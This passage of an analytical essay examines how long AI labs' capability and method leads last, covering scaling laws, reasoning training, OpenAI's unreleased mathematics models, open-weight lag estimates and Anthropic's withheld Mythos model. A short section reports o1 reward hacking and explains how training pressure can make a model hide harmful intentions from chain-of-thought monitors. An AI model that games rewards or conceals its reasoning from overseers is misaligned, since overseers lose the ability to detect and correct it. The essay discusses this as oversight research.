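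A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had implied that a lab with ten times as much computing should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's results implied that both should grow about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule however long the run was, so short runs looked worse than they could have.

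The claim that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws rests on a single sentence by Buck and Anders, which gives no source, names or date. Several of the 2020 study's authors went on to found Anthropic and others stayed at OpenAI, so both companies had people well placed to notice the mistake. That makes the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Other evidence is thin. *Is the scaling race finally on*, written about a week after DeepMind's paper, observed that nobody had published a model far larger than GPT-3 in the previous year and suggested that the new laws explained why. Labs might have stopped building larger models because they had privately learned that size was the wrong priority, but they might also have found such models too expensive or trained them without publishing. The observation was also not quite right, since Hoffmann and colleagues list a model with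 530 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3. GPT-4 doesn't resolve the question, because leaked figures suggest its training began around May 2022, after DeepMind's paper came out. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody has said publicly how many months the supposed lead lasted.

If the claim is true, the secret was unusually hard to keep. A researcher who changed jobs could have passed on the ratio in one sentence, and any lab with enough text could have used it in its next training run. The recipe for a reasoning model has many more parts.

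### Which of these secrets mattered for risk

The most important fact to know early was that the reasoning method worked. It gave labs a new way to improve models after pretraining, so a forecast based only on larger pretraining runs would have been too cautious. It also gave safety researchers something new and useful to study, because a model that writes out its reasoning may reveal that it intends to deceive a user or cheat on a task. If they had known about the method in late 2023, they could have started work on monitoring that reasoning sooner. OpenAI reported that it had already seen o1 exploit flaws in its tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking.

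The Chinchilla laws would have helped with forecasting too. They meant that labs could build much better models with the compute they already had, and that the supply of good text would become a constraint sooner than people expected. They were little help in predicting whether those models would behave well.

Some details of the training method matter for safety because they affect whether people can trust the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down harmful intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and act on them anyway. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it announced o1, saying it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users because it wanted the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Yet in the same announcement it said it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. The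 two statements may be compatible, since a lab can teach a model the rules without punishing it for thoughts that break them, but OpenAI did not explain how it distinguished the two.

DeepSeek made a different choice and published it. It based the reward for helpfulness only on R1's final response, but the reward for harmlessness covered the reasoning as well. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Outsiders can therefore say that DeepSeek's training put direct pressure on R1's reasoning, but they can't check whether OpenAI's training did the same to o1's.

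The exact mix of training data probably matters less, and Buck and Anders don't think it is very important for safety. But the amount of computing a lab uses for reinforcement learning, and the gains it gets from it, affect how quickly people should expect models to improve. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI staff learned long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains. If outsiders had known this, some would have made less alarming forecasts, so private information doesn't always point towards greater danger.

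R1 does not show how labs train their current reasoning models. In 2026, Buck and Anders still wanted to know how much pressure the training of the most advanced models puts on the chain of thought. This pressure can be indirect, even when a lab rewards only the final answer. The same parameters produce the answer and the reasoning, so a model trained to sound agreeable in its answers may start to sound agreeable in its reasoning too. Outsiders also know little about how labs combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable.

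Another gap is in tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing an essay or giving advice. DeepSeek used a second model to judge R1's answers to these. When it trained R1 against the judge for too long, the judge's scores kept rising while R1 got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used the judge only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, and it described the general problem as unsolved. A lab that has since found a better solution could train models on a much wider range of work, and outsiders might see the improvement in its products long before they learned the method.

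## OpenAI's unreleased mathematics models: results public, model private

DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of R1's training. In July 2025, six months after R1, OpenAI announced a model that could write such proofs as well as the best school students in the world. The public learned of the result within days, but OpenAI did not release the model.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which high-school students write full proofs for six hard problems. On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of that year's problems. The best AI result the year before was Google DeepMind's silver medal for solving four, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

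OpenAI ran the test itself under exam conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet, code or other tools. Three former IMO medallists independently graded the proofs and gave the model 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the organisers had asked AI companies to hold their results until 28 July, but OpenAI announced its result earlier.

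OpenAI said much less about the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company described a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for the IMO. It credited advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation while the model worked on its answers. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, asked how the architecture differed from earlier models, what each problem had cost and what data OpenAI had used. OpenAI disclosed none of this.

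The missing explanation mattered because the result surprised informed outsiders. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 20%. In June the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that reinforcement learning on proofs would need more human graders than anyone could hire. OpenAI had apparently found a way around this problem, but outsiders who saw the result could not tell how OpenAI had achieved it.

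### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI had almost no lead over its closest rival. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, its reasoning system, had also scored 35 points, and the IMO's coordinators had graded its proofs. On 1 August Google released a faster version to paying subscribers, but said it reached only bronze level. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians.

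DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement. It was probably the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) reported to reach the same level. DeepSeek reported that the model solved five of the six 2025 problems. This result is weaker evidence than one from a live exam, because solutions had been online since July.

DeepSeek also published how it trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades to reward a second model for writing better ones. It added a check on whether the errors the grader reported were real. This method is one answer to Tao's objection, though OpenAI may not have used it.

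It is harder to say when OpenAI's own customers got a model as good as the one its staff had in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company did not plan to release a model with that level of ability for "many months". In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported that it solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. That score doesn't settle whether GPT-5.2 had matched the July model, because FrontierMath is graded on final answers rather than the proofs required at the IMO.

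*The Hidden AI Frontier*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, used the Olympiad model as an example of powerful systems hidden inside companies. It is a mild example, since OpenAI had publicly announced the model. The commentary also proposed treating the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", during which society could prepare. That requires outsiders to hear about an ability early, as they did with the Olympiad model.

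### Navier–Stokes

A year later OpenAI was announcing results on problems that no human had solved. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published around the start of August 2026, presented work by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. The company released GPT-6 Astra about a month later, in September, and by then it had a stronger model.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, they are

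∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (which tends to smooth the motion) and **f** any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force and forms a shrinking, stretching vortex whose speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The proof relies on an outside force, which the official problem allows, so it doesn't show whether the same thing can happen without one.

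OpenAI said the model's training began on 28 August. On 1 September it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, after about 88 hours. OpenAI published the proof three days later, so outsiders learned what the model could do only eleven days after its training began. But eleven days is short for a pretraining run, so OpenAI was probably improving a model it had already pretrained, and staff may have known for longer how good that model was.

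OpenAI's staff started the project because they believed a false rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They later realised that the rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. The two had instead solved a version of a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

OpenAI published its proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This let outsiders test the result without access to the model, but checking the Lean version doesn't show that the paper makes the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two versions did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version is a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced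 two different proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved but the proof still needed checking.

The proof also doesn't show how much the result owed to the model, the number of agents or the people directing them, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell. OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems when Navier–Stokes began to look promising, passed useful ideas between groups, and switched to a further trained version of the model partway through.

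Buckmaster raised another possible cause. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his statement that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and "did not get an answer". OpenAI later said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It considered this unlikely, but only OpenAI has the records that could settle the question.

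### The 722 manuscripts

On 21 September OpenAI claimed that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

OpenAI had asked several prominent mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group called AGMAI. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked labs to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and cost of each result, and the number of comparable problems the model had failed to solve. AGMAI also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

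On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. It did not release the prompts or the model's name (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

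These figures don't give a success rate. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one family may answer several of the problems, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Some of the manuscripts may also be wrong. The computing time per family is uncertain too. If each failed attempt also took three hours, each family took about 32 hours of computing rather than three. OpenAI also said that it did not follow its standard procedure for some of the results, including one on the Riemann zeta function.

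Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one of them, and it revised another fourteen. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the mistake. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, but only one of the seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

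By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He was more sceptical about how OpenAI had obtained them. The company said nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people could use the model and repeat the results. Checking the proofs can't settle this, because a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed to find it.

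On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results but withheld the evidence for one of them. It said its model had proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians could not check it.

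The model was still private on 29 November, three months after OpenAI said its training began. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes it mainly as a model for office work, law and coding and does not identify it as the mathematics model.

### How selective announcements mislead

OpenAI quickly announced what its models had achieved, but it revealed much less about how many other problems they could solve, how often they failed and what had caused the improvement. Anyone forecasting AI progress needs to know these things too. For example, a lab could announce 100 solutions whether its model had solved 50% of the 200 problems it tried or 2.5% of 4,000.

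OpenAI disclosed more about its failures on some occasions than on others:

| Announcement | What outsiders could check | What OpenAI disclosed about failures |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | Attempts at all ten problems | The failed attempts themselves |
| Ten results, August 2026 | The proofs | No count of failed attempts |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | A paper and a Lean proof | The total output for all the problems it tried |
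| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | The manuscripts, with Lean proofs for some | The number of problems posed, about 4,000 |
| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | Nothing while the committee held the proof | Little or nothing |

Publishing only successes can make a model look more reliable and cheaper to use than it is. OpenAI said the computing for its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, one expert compared OpenAI to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not how many other tickets they bought.

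Insiders can also exaggerate by accident. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom could correct the claim immediately because the list and the papers were public, but a similar mistake about an unpublished proof could last much longer.

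Selective announcement can also make outsiders underestimate a lab. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people who judged the company's progress by that model would have missed the stronger one it had kept back. Altman had warned in July that the Olympiad model used new techniques meant for later releases. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. Without Altman's warning, outsiders would have had little reason to think so. They can't tell how often a lab gets a similar result and doesn't mention it.

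First Proof avoided much of this difficulty because outside mathematicians chose its ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all of them. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five were likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that OpenAI had also been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but outsiders learned roughly how often the model succeeded and that OpenAI could misjudge a proof.

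## What open-weight models reveal about unpublished methods

DeepSeek's gold-level mathematics model came out four months after OpenAI announced its own. Like most developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek has far less computing power than the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Open-weight developers also have no access to the labs' unpublished methods. If their models soon perform as well as the labs' models, those methods don't seem to be worth much.

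The idea of "effective compute" makes this argument more precise:

*effective compute* = *M* × *C*

A model's effective compute is *C*, the computing used in training, multiplied by *M*, how efficiently the developer's methods turn computing into performance. Two models with the same effective compute should perform about equally well. A developer that matches a leading lab with a tenth of the computing must therefore have methods ten times as efficient as the lab's, including any it hasn't published. R1 looks like such a case, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took a tenth of the computing used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

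The argument applies only to methods that improve performance. Outsiders can't tell from a rival's high scores how a lab trains its models to behave or what went wrong in its tests. The argument also depends on how soon the rival catches up and on whether something other than good methods could explain its matching scores.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch used the ECI to measure how long open-weight models took to match the best score of any model between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch rounded down to three.

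The lag has varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private).

Epoch AI used a slightly different method for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's main score to be higher.

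The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Its ECI of 151.6 was above the 150.0 of GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, it was therefore at least five months behind. But Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the looser rule it could count as level with a more recent model.

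The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because four months lies well within the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had changed its method.

A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag depends heavily on whether developers can see the test questions. For most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

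This is probably because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public test questions or very similar tasks. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for the same reason. The analysts suspected that the gap on real work was even larger, but had no data on it.

The private figure could also be too high. Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where technical faults can make the models perform worse. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models on it. Few benchmarks include every major model, so the analysts also had to judge which comparisons were fair, and they left most of these judgements to Claude Opus 4.7.

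One study found that the gap between open-weight and leading closed models was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about open-weight models by measuring how long they took to match the first leading model of each new kind. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, across a range of tests, although R1 had equalled it in maths much sooner. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

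Both findings could be correct if open-weight developers are getting faster at copying the first model of a new kind while the best closed models improve faster still. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks miss part of the difference. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work.

### From the end of training to an open-weight match

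These lags start on the day a closed model comes out, when the lab's staff have already had it for some time. Adding the release lag gives the full wait before outsiders can download a comparable model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and DeepSeek-V2 caught up about 14 months after it:

7 months + 14 months = 21 months

Outsiders could use GPT-4 after seven months, but they couldn't download an equally capable model, look inside it and retrain it for their own experiments until month 21. DeepSeek's staff would have had their model somewhat earlier, so OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was shorter than 21 months.

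The wait is probably shorter now. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding Epoch's four-month lag gives just under eight months. Using the lag on private benchmarks instead gives about a year.

### How much computing explains

A lag in months can't separate a lab's methods from its computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do so with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted them for lucky guesses. For a model *i* with score *y*ᵢ and training compute *c*ᵢ, their equation is

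ln(*y*ᵢ / (1 − *y*ᵢ)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *ν*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the right, *β*₀ is a constant and *β* is the effect of computing. *δ*ₜ depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. *ν*ⱼ depends on which company made the model, and *ε*ᵢ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of *β* was 0.79, so ten times as much computing multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. We can also use *β* to express the other effects as multiples of computing. A company with effect *ν* gets as much from its computing as a small developer would get from 10^(*ν*/*β*) times as much. This factor, which corresponds to *M* in the earlier equation, was 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft. Shared progress over the whole period had the same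 effect as 7.5 times as much computing.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the improvement | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two companies | +0.3 |
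| Features specific to each model | −1.3 |

Computing alone could account for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues also calculated that computing accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's own performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the basis for their summary figure of 80–90% at the frontier.

Methods mattered much more for small models. The computing that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold between January 2023 and the end of the period, with company-specific methods and shared progress contributing about equally. A secret technique may therefore be more useful for making a cheap model than for building the most capable one.

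The company effects measure secrets only loosely, because they include anything that makes one company consistently more efficient than another, such as good engineering, better data, or training small models on the outputs of larger ones. Each company's effect is also constant over the whole period, so if OpenAI had discovered an important technique in 2024, much of its benefit would appear in the unexplained part, *ε*ᵢ.

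That unexplained part is large. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used their computing 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of these models specialised in other tasks, and some experiments turned out better than others. The spread suggests that knowing a company's methods would not be enough to predict how good its next model will be.

The results are least certain for the labs that matter most here. OpenAI's estimated efficiency was about ten times that of a small developer, but the rough 95% range runs from 0.2 times to about 550 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI were similarly imprecise.

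Because closed labs rarely publish their training compute, Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 was a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of computing in the table would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1. When they left out all 16 models, computing still contributed about twice as much as shared progress, but the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which is open-weight.

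The data also end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1. With those models included, frontier performance depended somewhat less on computing power, though that was still the largest factor. Labs have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, where a private method might matter more. The study is good evidence that scale drove most of the labs' progress up to early 2025, but it can't show whether it still did in late 2026.

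### Why a short lag can hide a large gap in methods

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer copy abilities without learning how the original lab produced them. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using about 800,000 examples. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME maths competition, not far behind R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, solved only 28.9%.

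Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI calculates could have provided 100 billion tokens of training data. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It is also unlikely to replace reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts.

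If open-weight developers rely on distillation, their short lag reflects access to the labs' products more than knowledge of the labs' methods. Rivals could then match a lab's scores within months even if the lab had very valuable secrets. Training for particular benchmarks also shortens the measured lag, because it raises scores more than it improves the model. The measured lag also excludes any stronger model that a closed lab hasn't released.

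A shortage of computing power makes the gap in methods look larger than it is. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if a leading lab's model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, a rival with the same methods but a tenth of the computing power would score about 65%. Training time does too. Epoch points out that a rival that learned a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. That alone would account for most of a four-month lag.

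A rough calculation suggests that a rival could make up most of a tenfold computing disadvantage without learning any of the lab's secrets. If the shared progress in the MIT data had been steady, four months of it would be worth about 1.5 times as much computing. If distillation is worth a factor of five, which is consistent with Epoch's "several times", the two factors multiply to 7.5. Both numbers are uncertain, and shared progress was not steady, since nearly all of it in these data had arrived by mid-2024.

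The original argument is therefore too strong. Open-weight models show that rivals can usually match a lab's benchmark scores within about a year, despite its secrets. But they can do so without discovering those secrets, so the secrets could still be very valuable.

### How methods spread

Some of the labs' secrets get out, and Epoch AI lists three main routes. Researchers gossip (as Buck's acquaintances at the labs do), change jobs, and work out what a competitor did from public information.

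Gossip also makes it hard to say how long a secret lasted. Epoch's essay repeats a second-hand claim that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that's true, the method was secret from OpenAI's closest rivals for much less than the four months between o1's announcement and R1's release. Outside researchers would still have had to wait for R1, because Anthropic didn't publish what it had found.

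People who change jobs take skills with them that no paper describes, such as spotting early that a training run is going wrong. Some have moved from frontier labs to companies with less computing power, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But many move the other way for higher pay. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

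AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented case of reconstruction from public information. A small academic team knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or training method. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The team published its work on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the missing details. Epoch estimates that the team used about half as much computing as DeepMind, so DeepMind's methods may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

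Published papers help the leading labs too. DeepSeek developed and published a more efficient form of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, so anyone at OpenAI or Google could read how it works. Companies that build open-weight models share more ideas with the labs they are trying to catch than they receive in return.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models, which suggests that gossip and former employees don't give them complete recipes. If they had complete recipes, they would need far fewer experiments. But some of the experiments test their own ideas, so the computing power used is only a rough measure of what they don't know.

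### Restrictions on publishing

Labs can slow the spread of methods by publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

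DeepMind's parent company published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who "cannot imagine" the company publishing the transformer papers now.

A six-month embargo is longer than Epoch's average lag for open-weight models, so rivals could match a DeepMind result before they could read about it. The vetting may matter more than the embargo, since a paper that fails it might never be published. Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية* reports that DeepMind stopped one paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable and less safe than GPT-4, and another about security flaws in ChatGPT, for fear that OpenAI would see the second as an attack. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block security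 research but gives the affected firm time to fix a flaw first.

Rivals could discover a training method for themselves, but they would have had less reason to look for safety problems in Gemini. DeepMind's restrictions on publishing may also have spread some knowledge by accident, because several researchers left when they could no longer publish.

Google was slow to publish safety information as well. It released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took three weeks to publish the model card, a summary of how it had built and tested the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) notes that the card was only six pages, although Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks.

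In August 2026 Google moved control of its AI work from DeepMind's London headquarters to Silicon Valley. Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, describes this as a shift from a scientific research culture to a product-centred business. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, became its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development. It isn't clear whether the six-month embargo still applies, but the reorganisation gives little reason to expect more open publication.

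Some of DeepMind's British staff also have contracts that forbid them from ever criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause after two researchers who had resigned drew attention to it in October 2026. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. In November Google said it had dropped the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires, but it did not change existing ones. British law protects some disclosures about dangers to the public whatever a contract says, but employees still worried that the clause would deter colleagues from warning people about AI risks.

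## Claude Mythos Preview: a model described in detail but withheld

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not offer to the public. Google had done the reverse with Gemini 2.5 Pro, releasing the model before publishing its model card. Outsiders could read about Mythos Preview two months before they could use a similar model, so Anthropic's lead in knowledge ended before its lead in access. With GPT-4, both leads had lasted about seven months because OpenAI published its results on the day it released the model.

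### From internal use to public release

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. This time it restricted the first usable version to a small group for 24 hours while specialists checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. They found no evidence that it was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic opened it to widespread internal use on 24 February.

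Outsiders first heard of Claude Mythos through an accidental leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune on 26 March, reported that Anthropic had exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files because its website software made uploads public by default. One file was a draft announcement of the model, in which Anthropic described the training as complete and claimed a large improvement in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity over Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model. The passages Fortune quoted contained no scores. Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with a small group of customers.

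On 7 April Anthropic published the scores and announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was withholding the model from everyone else largely because the model could find unknown flaws in major software and work out how to exploit them. The company's safety policy did not require the restriction.

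Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is therefore in the same class as Mythos Preview, but it isn't the model staff had been using since February.

| What outsiders got | Date in 2026 | Days after staff got the model |
|---|---|---|
| News that the model existed | 26 March | 30 |
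| Detailed test results | 7 April | 42 |
| Access for Project Glasswing partners | 7 April | 42 |
| Public access to a comparable model | 9 June | 105 |

Anthropic's lead in knowledge was about six weeks, and its lead in access over the general public was fifteen weeks. Buck and Anders put the knowledge lead at one month, which is a little short. Counted from the end of training, which Cloutier and colleagues assumed was in mid-February, the leads were longer, at about 51 days for knowledge and 114 days for access.

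In another way, six weeks is too long an estimate of the lead, because the version that staff received in February was weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the early version was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April version was much better. Staff couldn't have known in February exactly how good the final model would be, so their lead in knowing its abilities was shorter than their lead in knowing about the project.

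### What outside testers found

METR tested an early version during a limited period in March. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself needs. METR gives each model more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

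*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

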